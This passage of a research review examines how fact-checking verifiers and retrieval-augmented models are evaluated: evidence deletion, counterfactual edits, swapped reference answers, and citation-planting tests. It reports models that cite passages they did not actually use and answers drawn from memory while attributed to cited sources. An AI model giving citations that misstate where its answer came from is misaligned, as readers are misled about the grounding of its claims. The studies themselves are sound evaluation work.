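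Even with newer models, deleting a piece of evidence may not change the answer if the same information remains elsewhere. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) deleted one sentence or table row at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. For Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, the text whose deletion had the largest effect matched human-marked evidence in 62.9% of 3,279 questions. A small predictor that uses the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly each part of the text feeds into later processing, found marked evidence in 88.9%. The two methods were about equally good where a single deletion could change the answer. Deletion did worse when the evidence appeared twice, when unmarked sentences also contained it, or when the model could answer without the document. In all three situations the answer stays the same, although the model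 may have used the document in the first two and didn't need it in the third.

If the verifier keeps its verdict after the cited evidence is removed, its next citation helps to show whether it is at fault. A verifier that cites another sentence that supports the claim is not at fault, but one that cites something irrelevant or nothing probably is at fault.

An auditor can also keep only the cited sentences and remove the rest. This tests whether the cited sentences were sufficient for the verdict, whereas deleting them tests whether they were necessary. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both kinds of test on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, in tasks other than claim verification. When the models matched clients with financial advisors, the rankings of factors by necessity and by sufficiency correlated only weakly, at 0.18 to 0.35 depending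 on the model. The correlations were higher, from 0.38 to 0.87, when the models rated the risk of prompts.

Testing whether the cited sentence is enough for a verifier to reach its verdict is most informative when compared with its verdict on the claim alone. Suppose a verifier abstains when it sees only the claim, returns "supported" when it also sees the sentence it cited, and still returns "supported" when it sees the full document with only that sentence removed. The sentence was enough to produce the verdict, and the document probably contained the same information somewhere else. If the verifier had answered "supported" from the claim alone, testing it with the cited sentence would add little.

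### The fine-tuned verifier that kept its verdicts

The ordinary fine-tuned Llama was the most accurate verifier in the table, at 96.18%. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task, here FEVER claims with their documents, labels and gold evidence. For 93.87% of claims, the model gave the right label and cited at least one gold sentence. Yet it still returned the original correct label for about 86% of claims both after one deletion and after four.

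The evidence that remained can't easily explain this. A verifier relying on it should lose accuracy as more is removed, but this one lost almost none after the first round.

Its training offers a simpler explanation. Deng and colleagues left out claims labeled "not enough evidence" because finding documents for them would have required a separate search step. The ordinary fine-tuned model therefore apparently never saw an example where that was the right answer, and it kept choosing between the two labels it had learned.

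That makes the result resemble the forced version of the claim-only test. The model may have reached 86%, rather than the level of guessing, by remembering the facts, but cues in the wording of FEVER claims may also have helped. A comparison model trained with FEVER's own "not enough info" claims would show how much of the insensitivity comes from the missing label. Whatever the cause, a verifier can have excellent accuracy and citations while its verdicts hardly depend on whether the cited sentences are there, and the usual scores for accuracy and citations would not reveal this.

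### Newer models

The models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published FAE scores for a current frontier model. The nearest result for a large recent model comes from Usmanova and colleagues' claim-only experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had a net loss of four of its 55 correct AVeriTeC verdicts. That is an IS of about 7 if removing the evidence is treated as a single deletion. The comparison is loose because the experiment removed all the evidence at once and some of the claims had labels other than supported or refuted.

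*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It replaced the annotated evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims. The open model Qwen 3.5 then gave a definite verdict on only 43 claims in its 9B version and 21 in its 27B version. Passages that belong to another claim may be easier to notice than one sentence missing from a document that stays on topic.

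Results vary even more on tasks less like claim verification. On questions about satellite images that the evidence couldn't settle, *EarthRecord* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, but Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. When *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, abstention rose by at most about 11 percentage points in any of its eight models, which included Claude Fable 5.1. These figures can't replace running FAE on the model that someone intends to use.

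### Training on documents with the evidence removed

Deng and colleagues also propose a remedy, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL). It turns each training claim into two examples. In one, the model sees the full document and learns to return the correct label and the gold evidence. In the other, it sees the same document without the gold evidence and learns to return "not enough evidence" with no citation. The training loss adds the two together:

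L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(not enough evidence, ∅ | c, S without E\*)

Here c is the claim, S the document, l\* the correct label and E\* the gold evidence. The second term rises when the model gives the original verdict on the shortened document, so training discourages this.

The method works only if the shortened document lacks enough evidence to judge the claim. To find evidence that the annotators had missed, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B to pick out supporting sentences, and added those chosen by a majority of the models to the annotators' evidence.

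Trained this way on FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B reached an IS of 99.06 with an accuracy of 95.66%, half a point below the ordinary fine-tuned model. The shortened documents account for the change, since IS was 98.82 when training added only them and 10.80 when it added only the extra evidence annotations.

The extra annotations mainly improved the citations. On SciFact, the share of gold sentences that the model cited rose from 42.06% to 72.97%. Deng and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to cleaner deletions, which no longer leave good evidence in documents labeled insufficient. But the share rose just as much, from 42.77% to 75.27%, in models that never trained on a shortened document. More likely, the model learned to cite more sentences because its training examples cited more.

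The sensitivity to deletion carried over to three datasets not used in training. IS rose from 47.72 to 92.19 on SciFact, from 37.14 to 95.58 on Climate-FEVER, and from 44.72 to 92.64 on Check-COVID. The method also raised the IS of the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on FEVER from 59.95 to 99.04.

Accuracy was less consistent across datasets. On SciFact and Check-COVID, the REAL model scored within about a point of the ordinary fine-tuned model, but on Climate-FEVER it scored 74.86%, compared with the ordinary model's 84.45%. Climate-FEVER's evidence consists of isolated sentences from different sources, so the REAL model may have abstained more often because the evidence seemed insufficient. Some of those abstentions could be reasonable, but a test with only directional labels counts them all as mistakes.

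### Whether the hidden states show a return to memory

To find out what happens inside the model as evidence disappears, Deng and colleagues recorded its hidden state, the list of numbers that its last layer computes just before it starts to answer. They did this with the full document, after each deletion, and with a prompt that contained only the claim and told the model to use general knowledge. Calling these states h_0, h_r and h_K, they calculated

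cosine(h_r − h_0, h_K − h_0)

A value of 1 would mean that deleting evidence moves the hidden state in exactly the direction of the knowledge-only state. On FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, the value rose over the rounds for the original Llama and stayed flatter for the REAL model. On Climate-FEVER, the two models' confidence intervals overlapped. Deng and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the original model falls back on memory when the evidence runs out.

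The measurement gives this only weak support. Both differences subtract the same h_0, so even three unrelated states would give a cosine of about 0.5. Only changes in the cosine are informative, and on SciFact the original model's value rose only from 0.427 to 0.456. Each deletion also makes the input more like the knowledge-only prompt, which has no document, so we should expect some movement toward h_K however the model uses its memory. The REAL model also received shortened documents and moved less, which is evidence against length being the whole explanation. But nobody altered the hidden states to test whether the verdict would change.

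### Testing REAL on something other than deletion

REAL's near-perfect scores come from a test that closely matches its training. In training, the model learned to abstain when the gold evidence was missing from a document. Round 1 of FAE removes the sentences the model cited, which on FEVER include 86% of the gold sentences. The three other datasets cover different subjects, but the test removes evidence from them in the same way.

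The best IS may be somewhat below 100, because the verifier should keep its verdict where good evidence survives the deletion. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) had people check 250 cases whose evidence was meant to look relevant but be insufficient. The checkers rejected 10.8% of the cases, some of them because the evidence did settle the claim. If FAE's shortened documents are similar, a verifier with an IS of 99 is probably abstaining on some claims it could still decide.

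Qiu and colleagues also show how narrow the effect of this kind of training can be. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96.3% of 54 human-checked cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. They then fine-tuned it on data in which every "not enough evidence" example had a fixed marker instead of a passage. The model learned to recognize the marker every time, but its score on the human-checked cases fell to 1.1%. REAL's shortened documents are far closer to real insufficient evidence than a marker is, so a drop that large is unlikely. Still, a model that scores well on insufficient-evidence cases constructed one way may not recognize those constructed another way.

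Two additions to FAE would help. The first is a control test that deletes as many uncited sentences as cited ones, choosing sentences that don't bear on the claim. The verdict should stay the same, so a verifier that has merely learned to abstain on shortened documents would fail. The auditor should renumber the sentences after every deletion, since a gap in the numbering could also reveal the deletion. The second addition is a test that keeps the document at full length but changes the decisive fact so that the evidence supports the opposite verdict. Having learned to notice missing sentences wouldn't help a verifier pass this test.

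## Changing what the evidence says

Counterfactual evidence is a passage in which someone has changed the fact that decides whether a claim is supported. A model that judges the claim only from the evidence should change its verdict in response, but not in response to edits that keep the passage's meaning the same.

### Two kinds of edit

If sentence 1 for the Queen claim reads "Queen are a British rock band formed in London in 1970", and nothing else in the document is about where the band formed, the edits below should lead to these verdicts in an evidence-only task.

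| Edit | Effect on meaning | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "London" becomes "Manchester" | Changed | Refuted |
| "formed in London" becomes "not formed in London" | Changed | Refuted |
| "formed in London" becomes "first famous in London" | Changed | Not enough evidence |
| The sentence becomes "The British rock group Queen came together in London in 1970" | Kept | Supported |
| The sentence moves to the end of the document | Kept | Supported |
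| A paragraph about llamas appears before it | Kept | Supported |

A verifier that ignores the document passes the last three rows, and one that changes its verdict after any alteration can do well on the first three. It therefore makes sense to give credit for a claim only when the verdict both changes and holds where it should.

The label needs checking after an edit, because the edit may not change the correct answer as intended. If someone changes "Colombian" to "Mexican" in a passage about Shakira, the passage doesn't refute the claim that she is Colombian, at least under FEVER's rule about dual citizenship. The old fact may also remain elsewhere in the document. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which edits medical case records, therefore updates every repetition of a fact and every statement that would conflict with the new version. *Locally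 Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) changes exactly one claim in a passage and leaves the title and all unrelated content as they were. Only 71.0% of its 7,276 attempts produced an edit that passed its checks.

When a model filters the edits, the test set contains only changes that models can already detect. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a checking model detected 24.1% of edits to how widely a statement applied and 8.8% of edits to how strongly it was put. An earlier version of that dataset kept only the edits that the checker classified as widening the claim, and the checker rejected all 12 of the strength edits that had already passed verification. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a search agent also had trouble with edits to scope, although it kept its answer after 92.21% of paraphrases and mostly responded correctly when facts changed.

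### PAVE and the verifier's prior belief

The claim-only verdict matters here as well, because an edited passage may contradict what the model would have said anyway. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, built a test around this, called Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation (PAVE). (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to work from.) It works as follows:

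1. Ask for a verdict on the claim alone many times, with some randomness in the output. The main results use ten runs.
2. Call the model's prior belief stable if every run gives the same verdict and unstable otherwise, and call it correct or wrong by comparing it with the true label. This gives four groups.
3. Where the belief is wrong, supply gold evidence. Where it is correct, supply counterfactual evidence.
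4. Count how often the new verdict matches the true label.

The correction rate, CR, is the share of initially wrong verdicts that gold evidence puts right. The persistence rate, PR, is the share of initially correct verdicts that survive false evidence. The two combine into

Margin = CR + PR − 1

The Margin equals CR − (1 − PR), the rate at which true evidence corrects the model minus the rate at which false evidence misleads it. If true evidence corrects 60% of errors and false evidence overturns 30% of correct verdicts, the Margin is 0.30.

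A verifier that always follows the passage has a CR of 1 and a PR of 0, while one that never follows it has a CR of 0 and a PR of 1, so both have a Margin of 0. The passage is meant to contradict the model's belief in both halves of the test, so a positive Margin requires some way of telling whether the passage or the belief is more likely to be wrong.

The claims came from PolitiFact, the rumor-checking site Snopes, and QuanTemp, a set of numerical claims. GPT-4o produced the false evidence, either by changing names, dates and places in the real evidence or by writing a new passage that supported the opposite verdict. Each verifier was prompted to use "the provided information and your internal knowledge" and could answer only "support" or "refute".

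The table gives the rates in percent. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Verifier | PR, stable belief | PR, unstable | CR, stable belief | CR, unstable | Published Margin | Margin over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 40.8 | 67.0 | +0.235 | +0.137 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.3 | 48.5 | 43.7 | 60.0 | +0.085 | +0.072 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 58.6 | −0.004 | +0.024 |
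| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 60.8 | 29.8 | 47.4 | −0.115 | −0.172 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6 | 55.8 | 26.4 | 27.3 | −0.190 | −0.111 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 57.6 | −0.521 | −0.331 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 40.2 | −0.661 | −0.356 |

The published Margins are larger than the formula suggests because each is the sum of two Margins, one for stable beliefs and one for unstable ones, so it can range from −2 to +2. The unstable claims count as much as the stable ones even when there are few of them, as with Qwen3-32B, where fewer than 5% of the claims were unstable. Applying the formula once to all of a model's claims leaves DeepSeek-V3 first and Llama3-8B last, but it raises Phi-4's Margin above zero and puts Mistral-7B ahead of Qwen3-32B.

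Accuracy without evidence predicted little about how much false evidence would lower a model's accuracy. Qwen3-32B judged 87.7% of the claims correctly from memory and DeepSeek-V3 only 64.2%, yet false evidence lowered Qwen's accuracy by 43 points and DeepSeek's by 19. Size seems to matter within the Llama family, since Llama3-70B reached a Margin of about 0.50.

All seven models corrected stable errors less often than unstable ones, with differences ranging from about 1 point for Mistral-7B to 33 for GPT-4o-mini. Sun and colleagues conclude that firmly held mistakes are harder to correct with evidence. However, the pattern reversed when they ran Phi-4 and Llama3-8B on 3,000 health claims with more than two labels. Llama3-8B corrected 73.6% of its stable errors and 55.4% of its unstable ones. Its Margin on those claims was −0.007, compared with −0.661 on the main set. Margin evidently depends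 on the dataset as well as the model, and the effect of stable wrong beliefs may not be general.

Llama3-8B's main result is strange because the model gave up about 69% of its correct verdicts when the evidence was false but only 34% of its wrong ones when the evidence was true. One possible reason is that the true evidence was often weaker. For example, one claim, labeled false, was that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The "gold" passage mentions only that Romney signed the law nearly five years earlier and that many people saw it as a blueprint for the federal one, which doesn't show whether the claim is true. The false passages came from GPT-4o, which had instructions to create "convincing fake content". A negative Margin might therefore show that the false passages addressed the claims more directly, not that the model prefers falsehoods.

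PAVE's second part covers 3,995 news events from after the models' training ended, using only claims that the models got wrong without evidence. When given evidence, Llama3-8B corrected 94.8% of its stable errors and Gemini corrected 28.7%. Sun and colleagues interpret the high rates in some models as a sign that those models accept new facts more readily than they revise old ones. But every claim in this part is true, so a model that answers "support" whenever it is given related text would get a perfect score.

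### Letting stability choose between memory and evidence

The repair that Sun and colleagues propose runs the model five times on the claim alone and five times with the evidence, recording each time the probability p that it assigns to "True". For each set of runs it computes

D = H(mean of p) − mean of H(p)

where H is binary entropy, which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. D is a form of Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero when all the runs give the same probability, even a middling one, and it grows as they disagree. If D with evidence exceeds D without it by more than a threshold of about 0.06 to 0.08, the system returns the verdict from memory. Otherwise it returns the verdict based on the evidence.

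One example is a claim about arrests and graduation rates among high school students. From the claim alone, all ten runs gave probabilities above 0.98, so D was 0.001. When a garbled, conflicting passage was added, the probabilities ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 and D rose to 0.224. Because D rose, the system ignored the passage.

Across six models, the method scored between 57.1% and 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each score is the average of accuracy with true evidence and accuracy with false evidence. The method beat every alternative on four of the models, by 6.6 points for Mistral-7B but only 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini. For Gemini, a prompt that had the model compare its own answer with the passage's answer did 4 points better.

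Those modest scores make sense, because a stable answer can still be wrong. A false passage that persuades the model in every run leaves D low, so the system follows it. If the model has a stable wrong belief, the system can also keep that belief over a true passage that persuades the model only some of the time. The method suits only tasks where a verifier may use its memory. In an evidence-only task, it would automate the fault an auditor is looking for, which is letting memory override the evidence.

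### Swapping the reference answer

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task that clearly requires judging from the evidence alone. The model sees a question, a reference answer that serves as the evidence, and an answer to grade. It then decides whether that answer matches the reference.

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces Buffon with Joyce John II, a person from the same dataset who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap, written by GPT-5, replaces him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. For each swap, the researchers wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the new one, then had the model grade both answers against both references. A model that follows the reference should be equally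 accurate before and after the swap.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four question sets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and plausible swaps lowered it by 22.0 points. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest loss of all, at 59.8 points. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any set. A version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost at most 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. GPT-5's results suggest that some newer models have largely overcome the weakness, at least in this simple form, although Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of current judges.

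GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. After random swaps on SciQ, it accepted only 14.0% of these answers, although it correctly rejected 85.5% of those that didn't match.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers replaced the official reference answer with the model's own answer on questions where the two differed. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the loss almost disappeared. They conclude that the models can apply the grading procedure but fail when the reference conflicts with what they learned in training.

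If conflict alone were the cause, I'd also expect accuracy to have been lower with the official reference, since that was now the one that conflicted with the model.

The two accuracies were nearly identical. Many of the disagreements may be on questions where the model was unsure or where both answers are defensible. For example, for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism" and the reference answer was "separationism". Disagreement probably matters most when the model's belief is strong or the reference answer looks absurd.

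Other results in the study fit that reading. Losses were larger on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, which a model presumably remembers less well. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for question answering, where a passage was least likely to persuade a model about changeable facts. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so the effect of changeability is still unclear.

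Stronger instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it to grade solely by the reference, even where this differed from its own knowledge, reduced the SciQ loss from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the losses from plausible swaps on all four sets, but increased the loss that random swaps caused on SciQ to 66.2 points. In the 50 cases of this kind that the researchers read, the model argued in its reasoning that the reference was wrong.

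### Should a verifier follow false evidence?

A model that keeps a correct belief when the supplied text contradicts it scores higher on persistence in PAVE but lower on accuracy in the swapped-reference test.

The case for following the text is that the person who supplied it has set the standard. A reference may be newer than the model's training data, or deliberately fictional. If a grader overrides some references and not others, nobody can say what its scores measure. When a verifier follows its passages, people can also trace its errors to a bad passage and replace it.

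The argument for resisting evidence that contradicts the verifier's beliefs is that the open web contains mistakes and planted falsehoods, and most readers of a fact-check want to know whether the claim is true. A verifier that accepts whatever the search program found doesn't protect them from these errors. But resisting helps only when the verifier's belief is correct, and the verifier can't look up which of its beliefs are wrong.

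Llama3-8B, the worst model in PAVE by Margin, abandoned 69% of its correct verdicts when shown false passages, while DeepSeek-V3, the best, abandoned 30%. Scoring by the evidence-only rule would instead rank Llama3-8B above DeepSeek-V3 on those passages. That would be unfair to DeepSeek-V3, because the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge.

Some studies leave it unclear whether models should judge claims by the supplied evidence or by real-world facts. Shah asked models to ground their reasoning in the supplied documents but scored them against the real-world label. Editing key details in the sentences most similar to the claim reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on refuted English claims from 80.00% to 22.11% at the milder setting and 16.84% at the harsher one. Shah treats these edits as the most damaging form of corruption. But if the edited articles no longer refuted the claims, many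 of the changed verdicts were correct for a task that relies only on the evidence.

A score on counterfactual evidence therefore can't be interpreted unless the prompt specifies whether the model should judge a claim only by the passages or by whether it is actually true. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) has its checking model use only the passages, "even if they contradict what you know". A prompt that asks whether the claim is actually true should state just as plainly that the passages may be wrong.

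A model can also tell the reader about the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models reliably knew. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the model's original answer. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. A verifier could base its verdict on the passage and add that the passage contradicts its other information. This would follow the evidence-only rule and still warn readers who want to know whether the claim is true.

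### Order, surrounding text and language

When an edit keeps the meaning, the verdict should stay the same under either rule, but it often changes. Bernardelle and colleagues embedded gold evidence in irrelevant text from the Wikipedia article on llamas, at 11 positions and in prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy was generally higher with the evidence at the beginning or end than in the middle. On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82% with the evidence alone, 62% with no evidence, and 52% with the evidence in the middle of the longest prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy varied much less.

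Reordering the evidence can matter even without filler. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the findings in medical cases and changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of the final diagnoses, depending on the model. Some of those models had stopped early, before seeing everything. Among pairs of runs that had reached the same point with the same findings, all but one of the models disagreed on 6.2% to 20.6%. (The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached that point in only seven cases.)

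Models' verdicts also vary between runs with identical input, so a raw count of changed verdicts overstates the effect of order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate of change across identical repeats from the rate across reorderings. The same control would improve paraphrase tests. Reasoning models seem less sensitive to order than general models. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) placed a conflicting passage before or after the correct one and found that the order made less difference for reasoning models. When passages have no natural order, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) recommends averaging the model's probabilities over several orders instead of relying on a single order.

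Translation should preserve meaning too. In Shah's tests with unedited evidence, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.00% in English, 70.53% in German, 24.74% in Greek and 17.89% in Romanian. The balance of labels differs between the sets, so the claims can't all be the same, and these figures don't isolate the effect of language. A better comparison is between the original Greek and Romanian claims and their machine translations into English. Translation raised Llama's accuracy to 64.21% for Greek and 50.53% for Romanian. Qwen-2.5-7B gained much less, 4 points on Greek and 8 on Romanian. Since nearly all the claims were refuted, the scores mostly measure how often a model answered "refuted", and part of the loss in Greek and Romanian could be due to abstention.

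### Whether edited passages look artificial

A verifier might reject an edited passage because it reads like a fake rather than because it contradicts the model's memory. There is fairly strong evidence that implausibility matters. GPT-4o lost more accuracy from random swaps than from plausible ones on all four question sets, and Luo and colleagues found that models mostly resisted the overtly false passages in one benchmark but usually adopted subtler ones.

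*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial passages with 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, with most of the evidence found by web search. In one artificial dataset, 97% of the supporting passages contradicted the answer Llama-3.1-8B gave from memory. Such conflicts were much less common in the real evidence, where half of the passages were insufficient or did not clearly support or refute the claim. Models moved away from what artificial passages supported, but rarely did so with real ones. Tests built on artificial conflicts may therefore exaggerate how often a verifier will go against its evidence in real use.

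For PAVE, three people checked 100 of the edited passages. They judged that 92% were fluent and free of obvious signs of generation, and that 88% gave a clear signal for the intended wrong verdict. Entity swaps can change too much. In one example, a passage about a Russian offensive into Ukraine's Sumy region became one about an offensive from Germany into Poland. A model that keeps its verdict after reading this may do so only because the passage is about a different event. This could help explain why six of the seven models resisted entity swaps better than newly written false passages.

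In PAVE, GPT-4o wrote the new false passages while the true ones came from the web, so a model could respond to the difference in style, either by discounting polished text or by giving it more weight. Luo and colleagues avoid this by having one model write both the true and the false documents without being told which are which. VitaminC's pairs from real Wikipedia revisions also avoid it. An auditor who has only edited passages can at least have the model that edited them paraphrase the original evidence. If the verdict also changes after the paraphrase, the new style may be responsible, and the result on the false version is weak evidence of how the verifier uses facts.

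## Testing whether the cited passage was the one used

A model's verdict can depend on the evidence it was given even when the model cites a passage it didn't use. This can happen when several passages contain the same fact, or when the model had already learned the fact in training. Researchers have mostly studied the problem in question answering, where a model writes a short answer and marks each sentence with the number of a retrieved passage.

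### The planting experiment

The usual test checks whether stray words can draw a citation away from the passage that supports it. Wallat and colleagues introduced it, and Khan and Bhuyan run it in these steps:

1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and have it end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation.
2. Take four consecutive words from one of those sentences and append them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
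3. Ask the same question again, with nothing else changed.
4. Find the new sentence that best matches the old one, and see whether it now cites the altered passage.

One of Khan and Bhuyan's questions was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article about Ledger and described the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

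Wallat and colleagues ran the original version on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They planted short phrases from its answers in three kinds of passage. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when it was relevant but uncited. The claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized comes from this experiment. But the figure is the share of planted phrases for which the model cited the altered passage, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also counts only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the old phrase reappeared.

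### The missing control

A raw rate gives the planted words credit for citations that the model would have made anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore also ask how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words, and subtract:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for the sentence, the second term is zero. Taking the four words out restores the original prompt, and their setup always produces the same answer to the same prompt. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct therefore need no correction:

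| Dataset | Claims tested | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 371 | 52 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

On the three datasets that use Wikipedia passages, the citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. The rate was lower on RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers, but the experiment can't show which of those differences explains the lower rate.

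The control makes a large difference when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage in the new answer gives raw rates of 79% to 90%. But without planting, the answer cites the passage every time, because Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that were already cited. Subtracting the control therefore gives an effect of −10 to −21 points. Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence makes the effect positive again, at 11 to 20 points, although only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

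The missing control probably doesn't explain the 57% for Command R+. Those passages were uncited too, so the control rate should be close to zero. The citation format is a more likely cause of the gap. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so an altered passage could gain a citation while the original kept its own. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so a new citation counted only if it replaced the old one. The gap may also come from other differences between the two models.

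### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. A search agent issues queries and reads the results before answering. All three were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching a reference. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search, but no reward depended on whether a citation named the right source.

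None of the agents showed a detectable improvement on any dataset. On Natural Questions, the original model's rate was 14.0%, and the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, but only its rise on RAGTruth, from 2.9% to 5.9%, was statistically significant. That rise was smaller and no longer significant when the planted passage came from an unrelated question.

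The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. A fall of that size would have halved the rate on Natural Questions, so the agents could have improved by a third without the study detecting it. To hold the evidence constant, Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This unfamiliar format may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a model that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

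### What a moved citation proves

Wallat and colleagues interpret a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalization. There are two problems with this inference.

The planted words may make the passage look like partial support. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" made it look a little like a passage about who plays him. The model was also told to answer only from the passages, one of which now contained part of its answer. Passage 1 was still the much better source, so citing passage 4 was a mistake, but a model can misjudge which passage supports an answer without having taken the answer from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but didn't check a sample by hand to see how often it occurs. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, where they may be easier to notice.

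The original citation may also have been faithful. Suppose the model learned from passage 1 that Ledger played the Joker, wrote its answer, and then chose a citation by matching words. In the first run, the matching words were in passage 1, so the citation was accurate even though the method of choosing it was unreliable. A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful, since a model that answers from memory can still pick the best passage. The planting rate therefore measures how easily a few matching words lead the model to cite a passage, and sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many answers came from memory.

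*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides some evidence from inside a model that citations depend on matching names between the document and the question. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that answered the question and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The activations at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, even though the question was identical in both runs. Those at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. They conclude that the model relies heavily on this matching, which can run in parallel with answering.

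This fits the planting results, but the setup favored this result. The irrelevant documents contained randomly sampled facts about other things, so matching the name was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A harder test would use an irrelevant document about Uganda.

### Changing the fact in the passage

Editing the fact itself, as in the counterfactual tests, reveals more about where the answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. An answer with the new value must have come from the passages, while they attribute an answer with the old value to the model's memory.

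By this measure, the share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7% (Llama-3.1-8B), and was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Four of the six models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as to the rest. After the researchers changed the starting date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in two passages, one model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited both passages.

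The rates depend on how far the new date is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years, probably because a wildly wrong date is easier to reject. An early version of the test left the old dates in the passages' titles, where the models could still read them. Fixing this and leaving out questions that contained the old value cut Qwen's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

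This test can't always identify the source of the original answer either. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and for 191 of those it still followed the edited passage. We can't tell whether its original answers on those 191 came from memory or from the passage, because the two agreed before the edit. The test only shows which source the model follows when they disagree.

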